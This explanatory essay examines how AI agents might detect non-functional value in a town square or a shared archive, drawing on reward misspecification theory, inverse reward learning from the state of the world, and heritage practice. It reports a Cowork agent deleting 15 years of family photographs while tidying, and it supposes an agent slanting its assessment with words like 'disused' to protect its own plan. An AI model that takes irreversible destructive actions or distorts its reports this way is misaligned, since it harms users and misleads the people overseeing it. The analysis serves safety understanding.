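# How AI agents could recognise historical, social and symbolic value in environments they are asked to improve

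## What an improving agent can destroy without noticing

Non-functional value is the worth a thing has to people beyond its practical use. A wedding ring has it, and so do many ordinary-looking things, such as a bench where someone's father used to sit. (Software engineers use "non-functional" differently, for requirements such as speed.) The value may be historical, social or symbolic, and a newcomer often cannot see it.

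An AI agent is usually in that newcomer's position. An agent here means an AI system that acts in an environment to reach a goal it has been given. Some agents already rearrange people's digital belongings. Claude Cowork, from the AI company Anthropic, works on a folder that the user opens to it. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026), it then plans and carries out tasks, reading, editing and creating files without step-by-step prompts.

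Suppose a town council asks an agent to improve a square by making it safer, cheaper to maintain and easier to cross. The agent can survey the square, draw up plans and direct contractors. The square has old, uneven paving, a worn bench with a small plaque, a dry fountain where people gather once a year, and a statue whose subject some residents honour but which others want removed. All of these cost money or get in someone's way, and the brief includes no reason to keep them.

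### Why an agent is indifferent to what its reward omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes almost any autonomous agent as a reward function joined to an optimisation algorithm. The reward function gives each state of the environment a numerical score for how good it is, and the algorithm looks for the behaviour that scores highest. If the score is the same whether the bench stands or not, the algorithm has no basis for preferring either. "Indifference" here means only this lack of preference and implies no ill will.

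In the standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room holds many other things the robot could damage, and nobody can list them all in advance. Researchers call such damage a side effect, a change the agent makes that its task did not require.

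An agent that is indifferent to a bench will usually leave it standing, unless removing it frees money or space for something that counts towards the agent's score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a world with *L* attributes that a person cares about, of which the reward function covers only a smaller number, *J*. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. They prove that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it, spend the freed resources on a rewarded attribute and score higher, so the state would not be final.

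Their example is a website that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and limits on users' attention and screen space cap the sum of their squares at 100. The designers score only revenue and engagement, because those are easier to measure. Say the site begins with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a utility of 16. As the optimiser raises the two scored attributes together, utility climbs to 20, when all four equal 5. The score can still rise, so the optimiser continues until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero. Utility is then about 14, lower than at the start.

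The shape of that curve matters for the square because an early review could miss the harm that comes later. The agent's first changes, perhaps a lamp in a dark corner and a ramp by the steps, would please nearly everyone, and a council that reviewed the project at that stage would call it a success. If the agent kept following the same instruction, it would go on to remove the fountain.

A second theorem shows that the loss can be unlimited if a person cannot stay at the same level of satisfaction while one attribute changes without limit. Roughly, this means that even an endless supply of one good cannot make up for the ruin of another. Under that condition, optimising any fixed, incomplete reward eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, provided the neglected attributes can fall far enough.

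This is a worst case, because the robot in the model is connected to human preferences only through its score. An agent built on a language model works from written instructions and has learned from a great deal of human writing about memorials and old squares, so it may well spare the bench without being told to. But the brief is still an incomplete statement of what people want. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats a poorly or incompletely defined objective as the standard example of the value alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, and compares it to the difficulty of delegating work to someone with their own interests.

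Discussions of alignment usually concern moral values such as human life and welfare. Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, points out that the problem as philosophers normally frame it covers all human values, including aesthetic ones. She argues against full alignment in aesthetic matters, but an agent can know that people care about a façade without sharing their taste for it.

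### Hidden use, attachment and plain clutter

A feature with no visible use may have a hidden one. Perhaps the square's uneven paving lies on sand with open joints, so that rain soaks away, and a smooth sealed surface would send the water into the shops. The English writer G. K. Chesterton gave the classic warning about such cases in *The Thing*, a 1929 book of essays. A reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and proposes to clear it away. A wiser reformer refuses to allow this until the first has thought about it and can say what the fence is for. Chesterton argues that somebody had a reason for putting the fence up, and that we cannot judge whether the reason was good until we know what it was.

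Chesterton allowed for removing things, although people often cite "Chesterton's fence" as an argument for leaving them alone. In the paragraph after the fence example, he says that someone who knows how a thing arose may find that its purposes were bad, became bad, or "are no longer served".

Chesterton's test can permit an agent to destroy something people still value. Suppose the agent learns that the fountain supplied drinking water until the town laid pipes to every house. The agent now knows that the fountain's original purpose has lapsed, so the test allows demolition. Yet people gather there every year. Nobody designed the fountain for that, and their attachment to it grew after it had stopped working. Asking why a thing was put there would explain the plaque on the bench, because someone intended it to commemorate a person, but it can miss value that a thing has gained since. An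 agent therefore also has to ask what the thing has come to mean.

Other objects are just clutter, such as a bracket whose sign vanished decades ago or a length of disused cable on a wall. Nobody needs them or would miss them, and the council asked for this kind of thing to be cleared away. An agent that preserved every odd object would fail the council too, and might leave a real hazard in place to protect an attachment that nobody has.

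Telling these cases apart takes different kinds of evidence. An engineer can find out how the paving helps drainage by running water over it. Measuring the fountain will not reveal the annual gathering, and an agent that surveys the square on any other day will find an empty basin, so it has to consult people or records. Clutter is in one way the hardest to establish, because the agent has to show that nobody values the thing. If nobody objects to its removal, that may be because nobody cares or because the people who do have not heard of the plan.

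### Riegl's values of monuments

An agent that knows people value a feature also needs to know what they value about it, because that determines how to treat it. The Austrian art historian Alois Riegl worked this out in his 1903 essay "The Modern Cult of Monuments". Lamprakos explains in *Riegl's "Modern Cult of Monuments" and the Problem of Value* that the essay introduced a draft preservation law, and that Riegl wanted a method for managing the growing stock of antiquities in the state's care.

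Riegl began by separating intentional monuments, which people put up to keep a person or event in memory, from unintentional ones, which later generations came to treasure. Arrhenius (2003), in *The Fragile Monument*, stresses how far this widened the field, since any artefact could count as a monument if it showed considerable age, whatever its original purpose. Riegl then sorted the values people find in monuments. The table combines short definitions of these values from Burgos Vargas (2025), *The Modern Cult of Monuments in Current Architectural Heritage Interpretation and Management*, with Arrhenius's account of the care each value requires.

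| Value | What people value | What it asks of a caretaker |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Visible signs of time passing, including decay | Protection from damage, and otherwise no restoration |
| Historical | Evidence of one moment in human development | Traditionally, a return to the original state, at some risk to the object as a document |
| Intentional commemorative | The memory of a person or event | A pristine, unaged condition |
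| Use | A practical function | Maintenance, including whatever keeps people safe |
| Newness | A finished, unblemished look | Removal of every trace of wear |
| Relative art | Agreement with present-day taste | Intact form and colour |

Different parts of the bench in the square need different treatment. The plaque has commemorative value, so its letters should be crisp and legible, but the worn arms have age value, which a sander would remove in a minute.

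Riegl regarded newness value as the strongest opponent of age value, and the restoration of Chartres Cathedral in France shows why. For almost 500 years pilgrims venerated a dark wooden statue there, the Black Madonna. Restorers then removed what a plaque in the cathedral calls an "unsightly coating", and the Madonna became white. A New York Times report, reposted by Architexturez, quotes a visitor who had grown up hearing about the shrine from his mother: "The statue I came to see is not here anymore." But the white colour also had a historical basis. The Independent's *A controversial restoration that wipes away the past* notes that the statue was commissioned as a copy of an earlier Madonna called Our Lady the White.

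The same dispute extended to the whole interior. In The New York Review of Books' *A Scandalous Makeover at Chartres*, Martin Filler recalled the force of the "dark, soaring interior" he had first seen some thirty years earlier. Correspondents replied in the same publication that restorers had vacuumed off centimetres of grime left by candles and oil lamps. More facts about the grime would not have settled the dispute, because one side saw it as dirt on a medieval building and the other saw it as part of the building's age. The cleaned interior of Notre-Dame in Paris has revived the debate, which Historic Churches (2026) predicts will last for generations.

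Use value can displace age value just as thoroughly, and the change may be hard to undo. Burgos Vargas describes the Roman theatre at Sagunto in Spain, where two architects rebuilt the stage building in light brick between 1986 and 1994 and covered part of the ancient seating with limestone. The town gained a working theatre but lost the long-familiar sight of its ruins. A court declared the work illegal in 2000, but the demolition order was never carried out because removing the new structure would have cost too much and might not have brought back the ruins.

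The council's brief covers only two kinds of value. Safety and ease of crossing are both what Riegl calls use value. Cheap maintenance is economic value, which Burgos Vargas adds to Riegl's list because it influences decisions, while noting that it does not define cultural significance.

### The five kinds of cultural significance

Burgos Vargas observes that Riegl's list omits social value in the present-day sense, meaning a living community's attachment, which need not relate to a past event. The fountain is an example. The standard source for the idea is the Burra Charter, the guidance that Australian heritage professionals use for places.

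Australia ICOMOS, the national committee of the International Council on Monuments and Sites, records that it adopted the Burra Charter in 1979 at Burra, South Australia, and last revised it in 2013. The charter defines cultural significance as "aesthetic, historic, scientific, social or spiritual value for past, present or future generations". Bronwyn Hanna notes that the 1999 revision added "spiritual", largely in response to Aboriginal heritage concerns.

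One ordinary square could have all five kinds of value named in Australia ICOMOS's *The Burra Charter* (2013). The colour of the old stone has aesthetic value, and the statue has historic value whatever one thinks of its subject. The layers under the paving might have scientific value if an archaeologist could study them. The yearly gathering gives the fountain social value, and if people come to mourn or pray, it may have spiritual value as well. The charter applies these terms to more than grand buildings, and its examples of a "place" include a tree, a garden and a community meeting place.

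The definition also says where significance resides, which is the part most relevant to an agent with a camera. Getty's *Values-Based Management and the Burra Charter* quotes the full passage, which locates significance in a place's fabric (its physical material), setting, use, associations, meanings and records, and in related places and objects. A perfect scan of the square would capture only the fabric and some of the setting. The charter adds that a place may have different values for different individuals or groups, so the quarrel over the statue is a fact about its significance and doesn't necessarily mean that one party has misread it.

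### A shared archive

The same problem arises with digital files. Imagine that a local history society asks an agent to tidy its shared drive by deleting duplicates, giving files sensible names and saving storage. The drive holds eleven scans of one photograph, and only one of them includes the names pencilled on the back. It also holds a recording that is mostly hiss but has a dead member's voice somewhere in it.

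For collections like this, heritage workers pay particular attention to provenance, the history of who made, used and kept an object. Getty's *Heritage Work* compares several Australian frameworks, and the one for objects and collections considers provenance, rarity and completeness as well as the historic, aesthetic and social values also used to assess places. Tidying can damage provenance without deleting any files. Axios reports that Cowork can rename files according to their content. A file called "Box 4, from Mrs Hale's attic" might then become "Harvest festival 1931", which is clearer but no longer records where the picture came from.

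An agent can also do cruder damage by deleting things. In February 2026 the investor Nick Davidov reported that he had asked Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files, and that it removed a folder with about 15 years of family photographs. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* records that he later recovered them with help from Apple. According to the agent's explanation, quoted by Futurism, its script deleted what it had taken for a separate, empty folder, so the deletion was not a judgement that the photographs were worthless. Better recognition of sentimental value might not have prevented that mistake, but it would have given the agent a reason to check the folder's contents before running an irreversible command.

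Users may not tell an agent what to keep. Anthropic's guide to tidying files with Cowork lists rules for what to keep, archive or delete as optional context, so an agent may well start work without any. Amodei and colleagues suggested that a cleaning robot should throw out stray sweet wrappers but put aside a mobile phone, because the phone probably belongs to someone. That works for things with an obvious price, but a ticket stub from a first date looks much more like the wrapper than the phone.

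### The agent's tasks, in order

Heritage practitioners seek to understand a place before making decisions about changing it, and Australia ICOMOS publishes a flow chart of the steps. An agent in the square or the archive would follow much the same steps and also check its own competence.

1. Read the evidence already there, including what people have repaired, left alone or kept despite the cost.
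2. Find out what matters about each feature, why and to whom, from records and from the people concerned, and write it down in a statement of significance: a short account of what matters and which features carry it.
3. Judge how far to trust its own reading, given what AI models tend to recognise and what they tend to miss.
4. Identify disagreements, such as the one over the statue, and work out who has the standing to settle them.
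5. Decide what it may safely do while the significance of a feature is still uncertain, and what has to wait.
6. Choose for each feature between retention (leaving it as it is), repair (mending it while keeping most of its fabric) and replacement (putting a new one in its place).
7. Leave a record that lets other people test whether it recognised what it should have left alone.

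## Reading what people have kept as evidence of what they value

The agent in the square can look around before it asks anyone anything. People have used the place for decades and have had chances to remove whatever annoyed them, but the bench is still there. Perhaps somebody wants it, or perhaps nobody got round to taking it away, and the agent needs a way to judge which explanation is more likely.

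*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) turns this kind of reasoning into an algorithm. It starts from the observation that people who act in a place have already arranged it, at least partly, to suit themselves. In the paper's running example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase that stands in the way. The robot can see that the vase is intact, even though Alice has been walking around the same room. If she didn't care about vases, she might well have broken this one by now, so she probably does care.

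People often leave a preference out of their instructions because their surroundings already satisfy it. For example, people rarely tell a contractor to leave a plaque on a bench if it has always been there. An agent can therefore sensibly look to the surroundings for preferences that the instructions omit.

### From an intact vase to a reward function

The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), begins with a list of features. These are measurable facts about a state of the environment, such as how many vases lie broken or whether Alice is standing on a carpet. Each feature has a weight, and Alice's reward in state s is the weighted sum

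r(s; θ) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …

where f₁, f₂ and so on are the feature values and θ stands for all the weights together. A negative weight on broken vases means that Alice dislikes them. The robot does not know θ and has to estimate it.

Next comes a model of Alice's behaviour. RLSP assumes that she is nearly rational, so that in state s she takes action a with probability

π(a | s, θ) = exp(Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′; θ))

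The sum runs over every action a′ she could take. Q is the total reward she can expect if she takes an action and then keeps choosing in the same way. When one action is much better than the rest, she almost always takes it, and when the actions are about equally good, she picks nearly at random.

The robot arrives after Alice has acted for T steps, and it sees only the resulting state, s₀. Many different pasts could have led there. A past τ is a sequence of states and actions that ends in s₀, and its probability is

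p(τ | θ) = p(first state) × Π [π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)]

where the product runs over the steps and P is the chance that an action leads from one state to the next. Adding up all the possible pasts gives the likelihood of what the robot sees:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

RLSP then looks for the weights that make this state most likely, with a prior p(θ) that favours small weights:

θ* = argmax [ln p(s₀ | θ) + ln p(θ)]

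The algorithm finds the weights through repeated small adjustments. For each possible past, it works out how the weights should change to make that past more likely. It then averages those changes, giving more influence to pasts that are plausible under its current guess.

In a simplified case, Alice can reach her door by two equally short routes, one of which goes through the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she takes each route half the time, so the chance of finding it intact is 0.5. If breaking it would reduce her reward by 2 units, the formula for π makes that chance 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88, which is about 1.8 times as high. A reduction of 5 units would raise the chance to 0.99, and larger reductions would raise it further. One intact vase therefore puts no upper limit on how much Alice might mind breaking it, and only the prior keeps the estimate finite.

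Finally, the robot multiplies the weights of the task it was given by a number λ, which sets how much the task counts, and adds the result to the inferred weights.

### Five small worlds

In 2019 the researchers tested RLSP in five gridworlds, simulated floor plans in which a robot moves one square at a time. They gave the robot a task reward that left out something Alice wanted, and compared its behaviour with what Alice would have preferred. The table gives the results for the tests in which the robot knew where Alice had started.

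| World | What the robot finds | What RLSP infers | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | An intact vase on the way to the purple door | Broken vases are bad, carpets slightly good | Walks round the vase |
| Toy train | A working train moving along a track | Broken trains and vases are bad, and the train's position is irrelevant | Avoids both |
| Apples | Two apples in a basket that was empty when Alice began | Apples belong in the basket | Harvests apples, although its task reward is zero |
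| Batteries | A running train, with one of two spare batteries gone | A running train is good, spare batteries are bad | Puts the last battery in the train |
| Distant vase | An intact vase far from Alice's route | Almost nothing about vases | Breaks the vase |

The train world shows why an agent should not simply try to keep everything as it found it. One rival method penalised any departure from the features the robot saw on arrival, so the robot broke the train at once, because a moving train keeps changing those features and a broken one stays where it is. Another rival, relative reachability, penalises closing off future states. With that method the robot left the train intact but would not harvest apples. The yearly gathering in the square is like the moving train. Railings round the fountain would protect all its stones but could end the gathering.

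RLSP got the batteries right, but its inference was less reassuring. It concluded that Alice wanted the train to run and also that she disliked spare batteries, because the two wishes are nearly impossible to tell apart from a single state. The same confusion could arise in the history society's archive. If members threw out a box of cassettes after copying them, an agent that saw only the result might infer that they disliked cassettes, rather than that they no longer needed them once they had the recordings.

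Shah and colleagues got these results under very favourable conditions. They chose the features by hand, gave the robot the exact rules of each world and tuned λ for every method they compared. They call the first two assumptions unrealistic. Nobody can give an agent the exact rules of a town square, or tune λ by checking its plan against a list of what residents truly want.

The choice of λ matters a lot for an agent asked to improve something, because weights inferred from the present state usually favour leaving it alone, even though the task usually calls for some change. The council's request is also evidence, because the council would not have written a brief if it liked everything about the square. Shah and colleagues suggest separating what Alice wanted only for her own errand from the conditions she wanted to hold throughout, so that the robot drops the errand and keeps the conditions.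 They leave open how to separate them, and suggest that the robot might do better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask her.

### The distant vase and the length of the past

In the fifth world, Alice started in the bottom left corner, and no sensible route to her goal went near the vase. The chance of finding it intact was about 1 whether she loved vases or hated them, so its survival is no evidence of her preference. RLSP therefore gives broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot breaks the vase, which is on its own route.

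The robot's inference was correct, but it was wrong to act as though a weight of zero meant that Alice did not care. It had only failed to learn whether she did. Shah and colleagues describe a slower version of the method that estimates a range of plausible weights. A robot using it could detect that the weight on vases was still uncertain and ask Alice about them.

When the researchers withheld Alice's starting point and had the robot treat every starting state as equally likely, the robot spared the distant vase. In some of the pasts it now considered, Alice started at the purple door and her shortest route would have gone through that vase, so its survival was evidence that she wanted it intact. The change weakened the evidence about the vase in the first room, because in many of the new pasts Alice had no chance to break it, but the robot still avoided it. The robot also stopped inferring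 that Alice liked carpets, which it had done because the few routes possible from her known starting point usually crossed them.

The robot spared the distant vase only because its reasoning relied on journeys that Alice never made. A better-informed robot would have broken the vase, so this success is fragile. An agent that researches the square's history thoroughly will sometimes find that nobody ever had occasion to remove a feature, and it should then treat the feature's significance as an open question.

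What the robot learns also depends on T, the assumed length of the past. If it assumes that Alice has acted for only a step or two, it learns little, because almost any goal could explain what it sees. If it assumes a longer past than the real one, it still learns what to leave alone, because a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence of care. But it gets worse at learning what Alice wanted done. If the robot assumes she had 100 steps, two gathered apples suggest that she hardly cared about apples, since she could have picked many more.

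If a fountain in an old square has survived for forty years, that is stronger evidence that people value it than if it had survived for four, provided that they had real opportunities to remove it. A single renovation that took the trouble to work around the fountain may be better evidence than several decades in which nobody proposed any change. An agent could also wrongly decide that a yearly gathering in the square barely matters because it takes up only one day in 365.

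### Running the simulation backwards

RLSP sums over every possible past, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces the full sum with samples. Its method, Deep RLSP, trains neural networks to predict what action someone probably took just before a given moment and what the world probably looked like before that action. The system steps backwards from the observed state to build a plausible past. It then simulates forwards from the start of that past, using its current guess about what the person wanted, and compares the features of the two runs.

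Suppose the method currently guesses that Alice wants the vase broken. The backward run starts from an intact vase and keeps it intact, while the forward run breaks it. Because the two runs differ, the method lowers the weight on broken vases, then repeats the process until they agree.

Deep RLSP behaved like RLSP on the original gridworlds when given the same hand-written features. Lindner and colleagues also tested it on bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo, where a second network learned the features by compressing each state into 30 numbers. From one snapshot of a two-legged "half-cheetah" running forwards, the system learned to run with a score of about 4,600, compared with about 13,200 when trained on the true reward. From one snapshot of the cheetah balancing on its front leg, it learned to balance fairly well, though it sometimes fell over. Each snapshot included the speed of every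 joint, so it held more information than a photograph.

A much simpler method, which only rewards states that resemble the snapshot, did better than simulating the past at running backwards, scoring about 12,400 against 5,700, but failed completely at balancing. Simulating the past was worth the effort where the present state alone did not make the behaviour obvious, as is usually the case with an old bench.

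The short length of the simulated past remains a serious obstacle. Deep RLSP simulated at most ten steps back. When the researchers tried up to 30, small errors in the backward simulation accumulated and the results got worse. A square acquires its meanings over decades, far longer than the past simulated in any of these experiments.

Related work has made backward inference less computationally demanding and applied it to real traces, but still over short spans. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) inferred where a simulated figure was heading from a single frame. They adapted a computer graphics technique that traces light backwards from the camera instead of forwards from every lamp. An earlier method needed more than 300,000 sampled paths for each possible goal, and theirs needed ten. *Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026) reconstructs what people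 have just touched or done from heat and ultraviolet traces, which last for seconds or minutes, though several pasts can fit the same traces even over that short a period.

### Shelves and desktops in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems mostly leave out the explicit simulation and use a language model to interpret the arrangement of a place directly. For *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) hired 72 online workers to arrange household objects in pantries, fridges, bathroom cabinets, dressers and display shelves. Models then had to put further objects where a given person would have put them, using that person's other arrangements, the objects already in place, or both.

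The best system used both an earlier arrangement and the current shelf, and chose the right spot 59% of the time. A system that used a single earlier arrangement and ignored the current shelf reached 44%, and one that saw only the current shelf reached 37%, or 31% in kinds of furniture new to it. The shelf-only scores are hard to compare with the others because that system was a small specialised network, while the other two used a 2023 version of GPT-4. Current models might score higher throughout. Still, the result is consistent with the example of the distant vase, in that a single state leaves a lot undetermined and a record of earlier choices helps. People also found the task hard. For one type of furniture, raters answered 27% of the time that no system's arrangement perfectly matched the person's preferences, and some explained that the preferences themselves were unclear.

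The workers in this research arranged objects supplied by the researchers, so the data can't show an agent how people place things that have personal meaning to them. The researchers also plan to make their system ignore odd placements, such as a coffee mug in the fridge. That makes sense for groceries, but in a real home a chipped mug standing alone on the mantelpiece is also an odd placement, and the oddness is the best visible clue that someone values the mug for more than its use.

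According to *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025), software agents on a computer learn what a user prefers mainly from past conversations and stored personal data such as documents and notes. An agent may learn from a folder of letters why a recording matters, which it could not learn from the recording's file size and date. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) treats meeting users' unstated expectations as an ability to test in its own right. In one example, a user at a medical appointment asks for "do not disturb", and an agent that silences every call may cut off an emergency contact. Here too, the agent has to infer from the situation what the user did not say.

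### Survival and upkeep: the bench

None of these systems calculates how strongly the agent should treat a bench's survival as evidence that people value it. Bayes' rule can do this, given some assumptions. The numbers below are invented and are only for comparing two kinds of evidence.

Suppose the agent begins with a probability of 0.2 that people want this particular bench kept. The bench has stood for 40 years. If people want it, it had a 0.9 chance of lasting that long. If they don't, the chance was still 0.6, because benches are sturdy and removing one takes money and effort. The updated probability is

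(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 0.27

Forty years of survival have barely moved the estimate. Now the agent finds in the council's accounts that the town has repaired the bench three times, at a total cost greater than the price of a new one. Say that the chance of such repairs, for a bench that has survived, is 0.3 if people want it and 0.02 if they don't. Then

(0.27 × 0.3) / (0.27 × 0.3 + 0.73 × 0.02) ≈ 0.85

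A wanted bench is 1.5 times as likely to survive as an unwanted one, and 15 times as likely to be repeatedly repaired for more than it would cost to replace. Survival is therefore weak evidence that people value a bench, while these repairs are strong evidence. Unwanted things often survive, but people seldom keep spending that much on repairs unless they want that particular thing.

The comparison with a new bench also helps to separate non-functional value from usefulness. Anyone who only wanted a seat would have been just as happy with the cheaper replacement. Whoever paid more must have valued something that a new bench would lack, although the accounts may not show whether that was the plaque, the ironwork or a promise to a family.

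People reason about effort in much the same way. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger showed 40 participants floor plans in which someone had left a small pile of biscuit crumbs, and asked which door the person had used and which corner they were heading for. A model that reconstructed possible walks, assuming that people avoid needless steps, closely matched the participants' answers (correlation 0.94). A review by Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) adds that people can judge from an object how much skill and effort went into it, and that they take small imperfections as a sign that it was made by hand. When no accounts exist, an agent could look for similar signs on the bench, such as a slat in a different wood or screws of several ages.

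In the shared archive, survival is even weaker evidence of value. Keeping a file takes almost no effort, and people copy whole drives to new computers without opening a folder. If a wanted file had a 0.99 chance of surviving and an unwanted one 0.95, the agent's probability that a surviving file was wanted would rise only from 0.2 to 0.21. The effort people put into a file is still informative. Somebody scanned the back of the photograph to save the pencilled names, and somebody may have sat through the whole hissing tape to digitise it.

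### Poverty, habit, law and neglect

The strength of the bench evidence depends on how likely that evidence would be if nobody cared about the bench, which depends on circumstances the agent may not know. The table shows that small changes to the assumptions can undo the conclusion. Every row starts from a prior of 0.2, and the last two include the original evidence of survival.

| What the agent learns | Chance if wanted | Chance if unwanted | Resulting probability that people want the bench |
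|---|---|---|---|
| It survived, in a town that could not afford to replace benches | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| The council made the three repairs, but repairs most of its property on a fixed schedule | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| Nobody made such repairs | 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.21 |

If a town was too poor to replace a bench, the bench's survival is almost no evidence that people were attached to it, because the town would have kept it anyway. Lindner and colleagues note more generally that an agent must distinguish what people deliberately arranged from what they could not control. RLSP can do this in principle because it considers only actions that were available to Alice, but the agent's model of the past then has to include the town's budget.

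A council may keep repairing a bench out of habit rather than because people value it. If repairs and new furniture come from separate budgets, signing the same repair order every few years may be easier than replacing the bench. *Deep Personalization* (2026) addresses a similar problem in software by instructing a desktop assistant not to treat an application, domain or task as a preference merely because it recurs. A change in the council's routine would be better evidence. If the council switched suppliers and replaced every other bench in town but still repaired this one, habit would be a poor explanation.

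Law interferes differently. An owner who repairs a listed façade under threat of a fine has shown only a wish to avoid the fine. But somebody once thought the façade worth protecting, and the listing may record why. The agent should therefore stop treating the repairs as a sign of the owner's feelings and go to find the reasons for the listing. (RLSP could not separate the two parties anyway, since it assumes a single human with one set of wishes.)

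Neglect causes the opposite error. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so the mess reveals little about how tidy he would like it to be. Similarly, the people who gather at the dry fountain each year may have neither the money nor the authority to repair it. In the bench example, a lack of costly repairs lowers the probability only from 0.27 to 0.21, because even people who love a bench usually don't pay for three repairs. An agent that treated decay as proof of indifference would lower the probability much further.

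Relying on expenditure also biases the agent towards what people with money value, because people without it may care for a place and leave no financial record. Putting a jar of fresh flowers beside the bench every spring costs little but takes persistence, and the agent should count that as upkeep too.

### Value that nobody made and features nobody listed

Some things are valuable even though nobody acted to produce or maintain them. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people plainly want but which is there in spite of human action, so RLSP would not infer the preference. Examples in the square include a tree that seeded itself by the wall and the colour that weather has given the stone. Much of what Riegl called age value is like this, since nobody decides to make a surface look old.

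People's choice to leave something unchanged can sometimes supply the missing evidence. If the town has cleaned every other old building but left one wall dark, the wall is like the intact vase, because people could have changed it and did not. If nobody ever considered cleaning it, the wall is like the distant vase, and the agent has learned nothing about whether people would miss the dark colour.

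A harder limit is that RLSP can only put weight on features in the agent's description of the world. If the agent describes a bench as "bench, wood, poor condition", no amount of simulated history will produce a weight on "the place where her father used to sit". The wording of a feature can also matter. Lindner and colleagues found that the simple method of rewarding resemblance failed to protect the vase in the first gridworld because the feature counted broken vases, and the method gave no weight to a count of zero. Counting unbroken vases would probably have protected the vase.

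Letting the algorithm invent its own features from the state would not solve this because, as Lindner and colleagues explain, a single state contains too little information to identify the right ones. The algorithm might assign a reward of 1 to the exact state it observed and 0 to every other state, which would fit the evidence perfectly but rule out any change, even moving a litter bin. Lindner and colleagues therefore trained their features separately, by having a network learn to compress and reconstruct states of the simulated world. A network trained this way on pictures of the square would learn what the bench looks like, but not its connection to the dead father, which the pictures do not show.

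Recent household systems have the same gap. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Meng and Carreno-Medrano, 2025) uses four factors to describe how people arrange objects: whether an object fits the space, is easy to reach, sits with related things, and is where most people would expect it. A planner guided by these factors arranged objects in a kitchen and a living room much as the study's participants did. None of the factors covers an object's family history, which may be why someone keeps an ugly inherited clock in the middle of the mantelpiece.

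Attachment may also leave no physical trace. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner note that people believe objects can be tainted by the emotional and moral qualities of their previous owners, and that reconstructing what somebody physically did to an object does not fully explain such beliefs. People can regard two identical watches differently because of what they know about them.

An agent can ask people for such facts. Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *EgoAsk* that current vision-language models cannot reliably infer from an object's appearance what it is to a particular person. They built a system that asks people questions through smart glasses as they handle their belongings. Of 18 trial participants, 11 preferred this to teaching the robot on their own initiative or answering questions afterwards, and participants reported that it took less effort to keep track of what the robot still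 needed to know. The questions were mostly about practical help, such as who owns a cup, what they drink from it and where it goes. Someone could answer all of them truthfully without mentioning that the cup was a present from a friend who has since died.

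## How heritage assessors establish what matters and why

Heritage assessors look for facts such as an object's history. In Australia, they have followed much the same procedure since the first Burra Charter in 1979.

In his history of the Burra Charter for Getty, Richard Mackay traces it to a gap in the Venice Charter of 1964, an international document about archaeological sites and architectural monuments. The Venice Charter was drafted with Europe in mind, and it suited few Australian places whose value did not lie in buildings. The most important revision of the Burra Charter, in 1999, explicitly recognised use, associations and meanings, and the rights of people connected with a place. The 2013 revision dealt mainly with standards of practice.

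### Significance before plans

Under the charter, assessors first establish why a place matters and then develop a policy for it with the owner. Work on the place starts only after that. Assessors consider the owner's needs, the budget, the law and the physical condition of the place only at the policy step. If new information turns up, they repeat the earlier steps.

*Conservation Plan* (Kerr 2013), a manual that Australian practitioners have used since 1982, separates assessment from later policy decisions so that assessors can judge significance without regard to what anyone wants to do with the place. Assessors may revise a poor assessment later, but not to support an outcome somebody has already chosen.

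Kerr uses a plan for new law courts in Sydney as a cautionary example. In 1961 a joint committee proposed to demolish all the buildings around St James' Church and set the church in a landscaped square. Those buildings included a Supreme Court from the 1820s, designed by Francis Greenway and still in use as a court. Nobody had prepared an adequate statement of significance, and the committee did not reverse its policy until the end of 1973. The committee cared about heritage to some extent, since it wanted to show off the church, but it had decided how the square should look before finding out what the other buildings were.

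The agent in the town square could make the same mistake. Once it has drafted a plan that puts a clear path where the fountain stands, any evidence of the fountain's value counts against the plan. The agent could play down that evidence with a slanted word or two, such as calling a gathering "occasional" or the basin "disused". To prevent this, the council could have the agent finish its assessment before it receives the brief, or give the assessment and the planning to separate agents.

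The assessing agent still needs to know that a proposal exists and when residents heard of it, but not which result the council would prefer. The Heritage Council of Victoria's *Guidance on identifying places and objects of state-level social value in Victoria* (2019) advises assessors to find out early whether a place is under threat, because a threat affects how they should interpret what people say about it.

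### Documents, fabric and memory

Kerr recommends visiting the place first with a plan in hand, then researching its history, and then going back to examine the fabric in detail. By then the assessor has a better idea of what to look for.

Physical evidence shows what happened rather than what somebody intended or believed, but it is easy to misread. Documents can themselves be inaccurate. Kerr notes that superintendents of penal settlements often left unauthorised buildings off their plans to avoid trouble with their superiors, while other plans show buildings that were never built. He trusts first-hand material more than later retellings and wants assessors to corroborate oral accounts before using them.

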